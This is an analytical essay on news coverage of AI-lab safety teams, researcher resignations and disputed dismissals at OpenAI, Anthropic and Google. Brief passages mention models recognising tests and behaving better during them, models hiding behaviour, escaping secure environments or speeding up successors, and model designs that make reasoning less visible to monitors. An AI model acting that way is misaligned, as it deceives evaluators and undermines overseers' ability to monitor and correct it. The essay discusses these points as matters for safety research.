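OpenAI then denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement. They all reported to Saachi Jain, whom the spokesperson called "our head of safety". Jain had been interim head of safety systems in July, and it is unclear from the statement whether she had since got the job permanently.

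Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) reported OpenAI's denial early on 18 August, US Eastern time. Engadget had repeated the Financial Times's claim the day before. It changed its headline and apologised for "the inaccurate information". It also wrote, without saying how it knew, that the only change to the team was that Scandinaro no longer headed it.

The Next Web updated its article about six hours later. It put the denial at the top, left the original text below, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. It also admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

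The Next Web handled the correction better than Engadget did, by showing readers that two parties disagreed and what they disagreed about. Engadget first relied on one newspaper's report and then instead accepted the version from OpenAI, which had an obvious interest in the outcome.

| Point | Financial Times, as other outlets relayed it | OpenAI's position | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scandinaro | Stays at OpenAI but no longer heads Preparedness | The same, as Engadget understands it | Agreed |
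| Division of the work | Different people are responsible for areas such as bio and cyber | Different leaders cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and self-improvement | Agreed |
| Where those people sit | In existing teams | The statement names only their manager, Jain | Unclear |
| The team itself | Disbanded | Not disbanded | Disputed |

The Next Web wrote that the arrangement was "not in dispute", which is a slight overstatement. OpenAI confirmed that it had divided the leadership by subject, but it did not say that the leaders worked in other teams. If Preparedness still exists, they may all be in it.

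Whether OpenAI disbanded the team depends partly on what counts as a team. If a name, some people and a set of tasks are enough, Preparedness may well have survived. If a team also needs one person to run it and combine its findings, it probably ended in July, unless Jain does this on top of her other duties. OpenAI could have made this clearer by naming the team's new head or saying how many people remained.

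Earlier descriptions do not help much, because they differ on where the preparedness team sat. During Elon Musk's legal battle with OpenAI, Zico Kolter, who chairs its Safety and Security Committee, listed the team separately from the safety systems team, according to techyes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, which was online in June 2026, placed it within Safety Systems. The advertisement also shows that the team already worked on self-improvement, so Scandinaro may have kept one of his old subjects and given up the rest. A similar advertisement from after July would help show that the team still existed.

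Readers can also easily confuse the team with the Preparedness Framework. On the day of the denial, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), in which it judged an upcoming model against the framework's thresholds. The framework was therefore still in use, but staff in several departments could apply it without a Preparedness team. The Next Web made a related mistake when it wrote that the team had "owned" the decision on whether a model was at a critical threshold. Under the framework, the team's tests inform that decision, but the Safety Advisory Group makes the assessment and the chief executive has the final say.

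### Repetition and incomplete corrections

The Financial Times's claim spread much more widely than the denial. Gagadget, a technology site, published the story in seven languages, including Ukrainian (Дорошенко, *OpenAI розформувала команду, яка рятувала світ від «злого» ШІ*). Fast Feed, an aggregator, copied The Verge's summary of the newspaper's report. The body of Infobae's *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos* (2026) uses a Spanish conditional that marks the claim as unconfirmed, but the headline states it as fact. Fame Systems' *OpenAI Disbands Its Third Safety Team in Two Years* (2026) said on 18 August that OpenAI had made no official statement, although the denial came out that day.

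None of these articles adds a witness or a document, so together they are no stronger as evidence than the original report. The denials also count as only one piece of evidence, because Engadget, The Next Web and ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) all quote the same two sentences from a spokesperson.

The claim also entered an incident database run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, which uses AI to write entries from news articles. *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* presents the dissolution as fact and classes it as an "AI hazard" because the loss of dedicated oversight could make future harm more likely. On 9 September, three weeks later, the entry still did not mention the denial. If OpenAI's account is right, the classification loses most of its basis, but a researcher counting hazards in the database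 would still include it.

Outlets that corrected the story kept parts of the original version. Engadget's corrected article still refers to "staff cuts", although The Next Web found no sign that anyone had lost a job. ETV Bharat replaced its headline but reused the old one as a picture caption.

Retelling a story can also make old evidence look new. The Next Web wrote that Jan Leike, the former co-leader of Superalignment, had told the Financial Times that OpenAI was neglecting safety for "shiny products". Leike had used almost the same words in public when he resigned in 2024. He may have repeated them to the newspaper, but a reader could easily mistake a two-year-old criticism for a reaction to the August events.

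### Wrong titles

Mint, an Indian business newspaper, called David Robinson the leader of OpenAI's Safety Systems team when he left later in 2026, but the same article listed Heidecke as the head of Safety Systems. Robinson led the writing of system cards, the reports on tests and risks that OpenAI publishes with its models. Mint took his career history from his LinkedIn profile and may have misread it, since someone who leads a group within a department can appear to lead the whole department.

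Jain had been running OpenAI's safety systems department since July, but Mint's readers could think that the company had lost two heads of the department within months. Robinson's exit was more likely to affect what outsiders learn about OpenAI's tests than how the company runs them.

Many readers made a similar mistake about Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone. The warning led them to take him for a safety researcher, but he worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general abilities from very large amounts of data. His exit did not reduce Anthropic's safety staff, so it does not belong in a count of safety departures.

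CTech also got a title wrong in its article on Preparedness, calling Denise Dresser OpenAI's chief financial officer when she was its chief revenue officer. The error is unrelated to safety, but it is a reason to check the article's other details.

### Counting disbanded teams

Many outlets called Preparedness the third safety team OpenAI had closed, but they disagreed on the other two. The Next Web counted Superalignment and AGI Readiness, while CTech mentioned AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* and a Hindi article from ETV Bharat on 17 August named all three earlier teams, which would make Preparedness the fourth, but still called it the third.

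The count "third in two years" can be correct, though perhaps by accident. Superalignment ended in May 2024, about 26 months before the reported end of Preparedness, so it falls outside a strict two-year count. That leaves AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. Without the time limit, the total is four, or five with the trust and safety division that OpenAI replaced in 2023. If OpenAI's denial is accurate, each of these totals drops by one.

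A count of closed teams also gives equal weight to a research group like Superalignment and a small culture team like Mission Alignment. Because Mission Alignment had inherited some of AGI Readiness's projects, counting both closures counts some of the same work twice. The overall direction is also hard to judge from closures without a list of the teams OpenAI created in the same period.

### Checking a report

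A reader can catch most of these errors by checking six things:

1. The exact post. Compare the title in the report with the person's own description of the job, and see whether anyone else supposedly holds the same title.
2. The date. Find out when the change took effect as well as when it became public, because only the first date shows whether it came before or after a model release or an accident.
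3. Who confirmed it. Note whether the source is a document, a named person, a spokesperson or someone anonymous, and which part of the story that source supports.
4. Where the duties went. Look for a named person or team for each task. If the company says only that the work continues, treat its location as unknown.
5. What the company denies. Read the denial word by word and list the claims it does not address.
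6. Whether later reports add evidence. Trace each one back to its source, set aside those with no new document, witness or company statement, and return to the original article a few days later to look for corrections.

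## Public statements by researchers who resign

When researchers publicly explain why they resigned, readers get the reasons first-hand and can avoid some of the mistakes that press reports introduce. The researchers may also reveal things only an insider could know. But many of the best-known statements are mostly about AI in general and only partly about the company the researcher left.

A researcher who resigns might complain that their team had too few resources, object to a particular decision, or call the company's culture careless. Such complaints are evidence about that employer's priorities. Other researchers who resign believe that no company should be building advanced AI systems yet. Someone with that belief could resign from even the most careful developer, so their resignation is weak evidence of how careful the employer was. Several of the best-known statements combine such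 a belief with a complaint about the employer.

### Too few resources

Of the researchers who resigned, Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, made the most concrete complaint. He wrote on X in May 2024 that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities, until they reached "a breaking point" (Fortune, 2024). He also complained that the Superalignment team was short of computing power. OpenAI's records could confirm or refute this, because the company had promised the team 20% of its computing power.

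Lawfare compared Leike's complaint with OpenAI's public promise of computing power and concluded that OpenAI was apparently no longer taking catastrophic risk seriously. That conclusion goes further than Leike's evidence, because OpenAI's leaders may have believed in the risk but lost confidence in the team's approach, or they may not have had enough computing power for anyone. Still, if Leike was right, the promise and two senior leaders were not enough to protect the team's share when other groups wanted it, which is fairly strong evidence about OpenAI's priorities in 2024.

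Replying on X, Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it. He did not say how much computing power the team had received.

### Opposition to particular decisions

Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026, as the company began testing adverts in ChatGPT. She had spent two years there helping to shape pricing and early safety policies, according to *The Safety Exodus*, an online article. In an essay for the New York Times, she wrote that she had "deep reservations about OpenAI's strategy", because people tell chatbots about their health, relationships and beliefs, and advertising could exploit these disclosures. She did not object to advertising in principle. OpenAI had already promised that adverts would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it would not sell users' data to advertisers.

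Hitzig's essay is evidence of how OpenAI weighs revenue against protecting its users, but it has little bearing on how the company handles catastrophic risks. *The Safety Exodus* nevertheless grouped her resignation with Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic two days earlier, and took the timing as a sign that AI companies were "systematically dismantling" their internal safety structures. Neither researcher described the end of a safety team, and the timing could easily be a coincidence, since they worked for different companies and left for different reasons.

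Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher who left OpenAI in 2025, had a narrower complaint. The American Bazaar reported that he told colleagues in an internal message that the company had become more hesitant to publish research critical of AI use. His claim is more credible because he wasn't seeking publicity and was writing to people who could have contradicted him.

The most detailed criticism of Anthropic's decisions came from Shaya Zarkesh, who joined the company in October 2024 to train models to use computers and later led an internal research infrastructure team. Zarkesh left around the end of August 2026 and three months later published *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), updating it on 1 December. In it, Zarkesh gave two examples of Anthropic weakening safety policies under competitive pressure. The first was removing its commitment to pause capabilities work unilaterally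 under certain conditions. The second was reversing a decision to end zero data retention, an arrangement under which Anthropic keeps no copy of a business customer's exchanges with its models. Ending the arrangement would presumably have made misuse easier to investigate.

Outsiders can verify that both policies changed, but it is harder for them to confirm that competition was the reason. Zarkesh, however, watched the company make decisions for almost two years and found that it set a very high bar for any decision that risked making it fall behind.

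Zarkesh also credited Anthropic with letting outside evaluators work inside the company, delaying its next large training run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. A critic has little reason to exaggerate these steps, so the praise is probably better evidence of them than a company blog post would be. Zarkesh set out much of the company's defence, which is that a developer needs a competitive position to influence the rest of the industry.

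### A careless culture

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's system cards, resigned in autumn 2026 after three and a half years at the company. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. He thought this had become too dangerous for more capable models.

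Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, where layers of protection prevent one person's mistake from causing a disaster. He argued that new rules would not be enough without a change of culture. According to the report reprinted in Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI safety leader quits, warning AI companys culture is broken*, he called incidents like the attack on Hugging Face "typical of the industry", given how fast and flexibly people work. His essay is therefore evidence that OpenAI was careless by his standard, but not that it was more careless than its rivals.

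According to Mint, OpenAI said it was working with more outside evaluators and monitoring its models in real time to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. It also said that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had just done both, but after the Hugging Face attack, and this timing fits the habit Robinson described of fixing problems after they appear. In its reply, OpenAI did not address his claim that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care.

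Mark Chen's July memo to staff gives that claim some support. Chen and Robinson seem to have agreed that faster releases made safety work harder, but disagreed about whether OpenAI could manage it.

Sharma's letter of February 2026 is much harder to use as evidence. He joined Anthropic in 2023 and led its Safeguards Research Team from its start in early 2025. His work covered sycophancy (the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users) and defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. In the letter, quoted by Global News, he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself and in wider society as well as at the company. He gave no example of a decision that Anthropic had got wrong.

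Landymore, writing for Futurism, called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics", and Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation* mocked its vagueness. Both criticisms are fair if readers treat the letter as an accusation, but Sharma may not have meant it as one. He was proud of his work, wanted to write and study poetry, and feared a "whole series of interconnected crises" of which AI was only one. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, he wrote that he had wanted to say goodbye honestly and had not expected so many people to read the letter. It contained almost nothing for Anthropic to answer, and it should barely change anyone's view of the company.

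### Objections to the whole industry

When Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world was not ready either. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, placed his exit in a series of departures from OpenAI, though his criticism applied to every leading developer. Obsolete's *End of an Era* also quotes him as saying that OpenAI's leaders would probably not find the statement controversial, and that being on track to be ready in time is a separate question. OpenAI said it supported his decision to pursue policy research outside the industry.

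Brundage had advised OpenAI's leaders directly, so his account of their views is informative. It suggests that they knew they were unprepared. They may still have been working hard on the problem, and Brundage did not accuse OpenAI of neglecting it.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 reached a far larger audience. Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he was leaving the industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself. He thought their safety work was inadequate under such competitive pressure, though he had not called it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also did not think private companies should decide alone whether to build superintelligence.

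Coxon had moved to Anthropic earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, which relays the Wall Street Journal. He left after four months. He then told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. That answer matters more for judging Anthropic than anything in his original post, because it means his resignation is evidence of what he believed about the AI race and hardly any evidence that Anthropic had lowered its standards.

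His remarks about OpenAI are a little more useful, because he could compare the two companies. He wrote that "many" people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake for civilisation, whereas Anthropic's staff understood it but felt they had to get there first. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) left out "many", which makes his criticism of OpenAI sound broader than it was. Anthropic had not responded as a company by the morning after the post, although two of its senior researchers had replied.

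Zarkesh's main conclusion also goes beyond individual decisions. Zarkesh left partly because of doubts that the world was better off with Anthropic in it, and argued that the company had sped up the race by advancing the frontier and putting pressure on OpenAI and Google. This argument is compatible with Anthropic being more careful than its competitors.

### What leavers saw and what they predicted

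People who resign often describe in the same paragraph what they saw at work and what they fear, and news reports tend to lead with the fears. The table lists observations and fears separately.

| Person | What the person could observe at work | Prediction or wider judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Leike | His team's shortage of computing power; disputes with leaders | The industry is late in getting serious about AGI |
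| Brundage | OpenAI's preparations, and what its leaders thought of them | The remaining gaps will occupy him for the rest of his career |
| Sharma | Pressure on people's values, without an example | The world is in peril from several crises |
| Hitzig | Work on pricing and policy; the start of advertising | Later adverts will break the rules OpenAI set for the first ones |
| Coxon | Colleagues' private fears; models that know when they are being tested | Pressure could lead teams to skip checks; AI could kill everyone by 2030 |
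| Robinson | The preparation of safety reports for 12 launches | Failures will become more dangerous as agents grow more capable |
| Zarkesh | The high bar for decisions that might cost Anthropic its lead | Distrust of rivals may stop Anthropic from joining a good agreement |

Coxon said that models often recognise a test, and he described this as a routine part of his work. This observation may be more useful to safety researchers than his extinction warning, because a model that recognises a test can behave better during it.

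Some of these judgements also formed after the person left. Zarkesh became more critical over three months of talking to employees of other companies, AI safety researchers and journalists. These conversations may have corrected a bias, but they also mean that parts of the letter reflect what Zarkesh later heard from outsiders, some of whom worked for Anthropic's competitors.

### Reasons for belief and doubt

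Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The company was reportedly preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so he may have given up a lot of money. This is good evidence that he was sincere but no evidence that he was right, since people also make large sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

Keeping shares in a company doesn't make a researcher who resigns from it less credible. Coxon still held shares in OpenAI when he criticised it, so he stood to lose money if the criticism hurt the company. A financial stake can therefore be used to support or to question a critic's credibility, which is a reason to be suspicious of anyone who mentions only the side that suits them.

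Public statements are most reliable when the researcher's own work involved the subject of the complaint. Leike requested computing power himself, and Robinson oversaw the reports that had to be ready for each launch. But neither necessarily knew what was happening across the whole company. For example, a team leader knows what the team failed to get, but an executive may know that another safety team received it instead.

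Leike and Robinson held different jobs and made their statements two years apart, but both described a company whose launches came at the expense of safety. Their agreement makes both accounts more believable, although the accounts are not fully independent. Robinson wrote that he was joining "a parade of former colleagues" and that he agreed with people who had recently left. Former staff read one another's statements and may borrow explanations from them, even when describing their own experiences.

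A new job or cause can also influence what researchers write when they resign. Leike went to Anthropic, a direct competitor, where he now leads safety research. Zarkesh wants AI companies to agree on a way to slow down and praised OpenAI for publishing figures that might help. Both had something to gain if readers accepted their criticism, though that does not make it false.

Outsiders find it harder to judge how much a grievance has influenced a statement. Leike had lost a long argument about priorities, and people who lose arguments about budgets usually still disagree with the decision. But they are also likely to know the most about the dispute. A specific complaint is useful if someone else can check it, even if the person making it is angry.

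### Why most leavers say nothing

Public statements by departing researchers come from an unusual minority of staff. Satisfied employees have little reason to publish an essay about their employer, and many people who leave unhappy stay silent because they want another job in the industry, do not want to hurt former colleagues, or have signed a restrictive exit agreement.

Suppose a hypothetical company has 200 safety employees, 20 of whom are seriously unhappy with its conduct. In one year, six of the unhappy employees (30%) leave, and three of them publish criticism. Nine of the 180 satisfied employees (5%) also leave, but each has only a 5% chance of publishing something friendly, so there will probably be no friendly statements. Every public statement would then be critical, even though 90% of the staff and most of those who left were satisfied.

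Suppose a second company has 40 unhappy employees out of 200, but stricter contracts reduce the share of unhappy leavers who speak publicly from a half to a quarter. Twelve unhappy people leave and three of them publish statements, the same number as at the first company. A reader who compared only the number of statements would not see that the second company had twice as many unhappy staff.

In August 2024, Fortune (2024) named eight safety researchers who had left OpenAI, including John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, said the resignations had decimated the staff who worked on AGI safety. Most of the eight had made no prominent statement about their reasons, so readers relied on his interpretation.

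Schulman contradicted Leike, writing that a lack of support for alignment research was not why he was leaving and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in it. Ilya Sutskever, Leike's co-leader, had written when he resigned that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. These statements may have been partly politeness, and Schulman may have received resources that Leike did not. Still, an account that presents Leike as speaking for the people who left is incomplete without them.

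Nolan pointed out that most public criticism by people who had left AI companies concerned OpenAI, and that Anthropic had largely escaped it until Coxon criticised the company. Anthropic may have treated safety better, but Zarkesh noted that few people leave Anthropic, which would also produce fewer statements. Zarkesh also found it hard to recognise shared biases while surrounded by intelligent, well-meaning colleagues. Loyal staff could be quiet because the company is careful or because they find it painful to think it isn't.

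### Agreement from people who stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered Coxon publicly within hours. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, adding that people at the company really did believe AI could kill all humans. He put the probability of that happening within the next decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

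Hubinger did not endorse everything in Coxon's post. He believed that Anthropic was "trying its best", whereas Coxon had called it irresponsible. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quoted a fuller version of his statement, in which he added that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about future self-improving systems. He also gave a longer timeframe, since "within the next decade" lasts until 2036 and Coxon had warned about the end of this decade.

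Hubinger's admission that there was no plan is the strongest evidence in the exchange, because he was responsible for the work and was criticising his own employer's position shortly before its expected listing. Some people suspect AI companies of calling their products dangerously powerful to advertise them, and Coxon had insisted that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt". Hubinger's admission supports Coxon, since telling investors that the company does not know how to control its future products would be an unlikely way to attract them.

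Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, also replied in a personal capacity. He wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned, and that companies kept going because of commercial incentives and a belief that their competitors were less responsible. He was staying because he hoped his research would make the worst outcomes less likely. Marks and Coxon had similar fears but reached opposite conclusions about where to work, so whether someone resigns is a poor measure of how dangerous they think the technology is.

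Others in the industry had already expressed some of this concern in "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 open letter that asked the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing AI development. More than 1,100 employees signed it according to Fortune (2026), or more than 1,300 according to Nolan. They included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. The signatures make it hard to dismiss Coxon's fears as those of a disappointed former employee.

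The letter did not protest against any one company, so senior executives could sign it without criticising themselves. Someone could reasonably want the whole industry to slow down and still think their own employer was the most careful company in it. Fortune included both the letter and individual resignations in its count of at least five notable "safety-motivated" exits or mass statements since 2023. That total measures public concern about AI and is not a suitable basis for ranking employers.

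Hubinger's personal estimate also changed as others repeated it. By October, the report reprinted in Formosa Deportiva attributed the 10% figure to Anthropic itself.

### Whether anyone can test an extinction warning

The same report mentioned critics who call such warnings unscientific because nobody can verify or falsify them. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* stated as fact that the warnings cannot be tested.

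The critics have a point about the headline probabilities. Suppose a reader is undecided between a 10% and a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. If humanity survives the decade, the reader's belief in the higher estimate should change from 0.5 to

(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 0.476.

Waiting ten years would hardly settle which estimate is right, because people who accept either one expect to survive, and if everyone died, nobody would be left to record it. A higher estimate is easier to test, at least in principle. Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, wrote in October 2026 that there was about a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI would kill everyone. If he had meant within ten years, surviving that long would lower the same reader's belief in his figure from 0.5 to about 0.34. But he said only that actions over the next two to ten years would determine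 the outcome, so there is no date by which he would clearly be wrong.

One reply is that engineers estimate the chance of rare disasters without waiting for them, by studying and testing the individual failures that would have to occur together. Researchers can do some of this for AI by checking whether models hide their behaviour during tests, escape from secure environments or speed up the development of their successors. Coxon's and Hubinger's arguments depend on models doing such things, so evidence that they don't would weaken the warning. The comparison has limits, because engineers understand the parts of a reactor much better than anyone understands a future AI system.

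Some predictions also include a timeframe. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who was alarmed by the Anthropic researchers' replies, recalled hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. If Newport's memory is right, that prediction failed. This is a reason to be careful with the timing in later warnings, though one engineer's mistake doesn't refute other people's fears.

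Coxon's claim about what AI developers believe can be tested now. Hubinger and Marks supported it under their own names, and researchers can survey people outside the companies. Nolan cited a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group, in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%, or 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's figure is not far from what many researchers already thought, so it is no sign that he had seen something alarming inside Anthropic.

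Complaints such as Leike's and Hitzig's can be tested. OpenAI could publish how much computing power Superalignment received, and outsiders can compare each new version of ChatGPT's advertising with the company's original rules.

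## Disputed dismissals, exit agreements and legal protection

In a disputed dismissal, the company and the employee disagree about why the job ended, and sometimes about who ended it. The company has privacy and legal reasons not to disclose what its investigators found, and the employee knows what managers said in the final meeting but usually not what they said to each other beforehand. The reason for the dismissal matters because firing someone for objecting is much stronger evidence about a company's attitude to safety than firing someone for a real security breach.

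The order of events rarely shows whether a company dismissed a safety employee for raising a concern. Safety staff raise concerns as part of their job, so nearly all those dismissed will have raised one recently, whatever the reason for the dismissal. Documents are more useful, especially those written before either side expected a public argument.

### Gebru and Mitchell at Google

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. She replied with conditions, including that Google tell her who had objected and why. She wrote that if Google could not meet them, she would work towards a leaving date. A manager answered that Google could not meet them and was accepting her resignation, effective immediately.

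Gebru posted part of the manager's reply on Twitter, and Platformer published her message to an internal group of colleagues and an explanation to staff from Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research. The manager's reply supports Gebru's account. In it, the manager said Google was ending her employment sooner than she had proposed because of her message to colleagues, which criticised Google's diversity efforts. Google therefore chose the date and justified it by her conduct, which is closer to a dismissal than to an ordinary resignation. In Google's favour, Gebru had said she would leave if the company did not meet her terms, and the company did not have to accept them.

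Margaret Mitchell, the team's other co-lead, then used automated scripts to search her own messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru, Axios reported in January 2021. Google locked Mitchell's account for about five weeks and dismissed her in February, accusing her of moving confidential business documents and other employees' private data outside the company. Mitchell said she had been raising concerns about race and gender inequality and about Gebru's dismissal.

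Mitchell's and Google's accounts can both be true. If the accusation was accurate, she broke a security rule that most large companies have, and did so because of a dispute over a colleague who studied the harms of AI. Google did not publish a list of the files, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the breach was.

### Aschenbrenner and Beiermeister at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, in April 2024. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported at the time that the dismissal followed an internal investigation, but that it was unclear what he and Pavel Izmailov had allegedly leaked.

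Aschenbrenner gave his own account in a podcast interview that June. The blogger thezvi discussed the interview at length in *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner had written a memo arguing that OpenAI was protecting its model weights and algorithmic secrets poorly against espionage, especially by the Chinese Communist Party. He shared it with the board after a major security incident, and he says human resources gave him an official warning for doing so. Before dismissing him, the company asked him about his views on safety, the "loyalty" of Superalignment, and his activity during the board's attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023.

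The main official reason for Aschenbrenner's dismissal was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier. But he said someone at OpenAI told him that the security memo was "the reason this is a firing and not a warning". *OpenAI #8* described this as retaliation and said its author had seen no denial. OpenAI denied it the following month, telling the New York Times that the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised had not led to his departure.

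No public record confirms the remark about the memo. If someone did say it, OpenAI had two reasons: the document would have justified some punishment, and the memo would have made it harsher. This combination may be fairly common, but people miss it when they ask which reason was the real one. A company that wants to get rid of a difficult employee does not need to invent a breach if it can enforce a rule more strictly against that person than against others.

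The Wall Street Journal reported on 10 February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president for product policy, in January. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the discrimination allegation "absolutely false".

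Demand Progress' *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), a press release from a campaign group, says OpenAI fired her "after she warned" that the mode would harm users and that its safeguards against child exploitation were too weak. Many readers will take "after" to mean "because". Neither side has published anything from the discrimination inquiry, and the colleague who was its subject also has a claim to privacy. Outsiders have almost no evidence for judging the dispute, so it should barely change anyone's view of OpenAI.

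### The dismissals of October 2026

Much more is public about Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper on "chain of thought", the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. They argued that developers should keep this reasoning readable, because it can reveal what a model is planning. Wang, later a programme manager on OpenAI's safety team, was a co-author.

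The Wall Street Journal's fullest account, which the Hindustan Times ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, describes two kinds of contact with outsiders. Both involved Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety.

Greenblatt drafted a proposal for companies to avoid new model designs that could reason for longer while writing less of their reasoning down. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August 2026 Balesni and colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

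The other contact arose from the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI let Redwood and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine its records together, and made Korbak the main technical contact. Redwood and METR had six days, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026). Korbak argued inside the company that METR was getting too little access, while Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

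On 1 September The Information published an article about a technique in OpenAI's Astra model that made the model more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. The investigators found that the researchers had set messages to disappear on some of the phones. A week later, OpenAI summoned all three to separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them.

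Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and the researchers deny sharing any with outsiders. Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice", which is plausible for people who work on AI security. If most innocent staff use the setting, finding it on a phone is weak evidence that its owner leaked anything. But the setting also deletes messages that could have cleared the researchers, so OpenAI cannot check their denial and they cannot easily prove it.

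The company's explanation became broader over the following weeks, but no more specific. On 1 October it said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later described a pattern of misconduct to Fortune, and *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) noted that the company did not link the dismissals to METR. It told NPR that the mishandling "went beyond" work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). This suggests the work with METR was part of the complaint. When TechCrunch asked which policies the three had broken, OpenAI did not answer directly, according to UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*.

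On 8 October, the researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They denied the leak and asked the company to keep its models' reasoning readable, honour its promise to bring in outside auditors and let staff talk openly with outside experts. They also wrote that OpenAI had been developing its internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation. That helps explain how Korbak could have acted in good faith, but he may still have broken a rule without realising it.

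OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October. They agreed with the letter about readable reasoning, said contracts with outside assessors were nearly ready, and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. In a passage reproduced by Financial Express, they also claimed that the investigation had found a serious breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", and promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. The company has not said what the conduct was, but if both claims are true, it must have concluded that at least some of the conduct was deliberate or repeated.

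| Person | Reason the person says OpenAI gave | OpenAI's position | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, through "unsanctioned channels" | Signal was not an approved channel, but its use was not the only reason | His instructions as METR's contact; the messages |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked secrets | The same | The permission to speak to Greenblatt; the version he sent |
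| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | The access itself was not a problem | Her requests to IT; a log of what she opened |

Neither side had published these records when the Journal's report came out in late October. OpenAI had not said what information the three mishandled or who received it, although Bloomberg reported that some of it concerned the architecture of the company's infrastructure.

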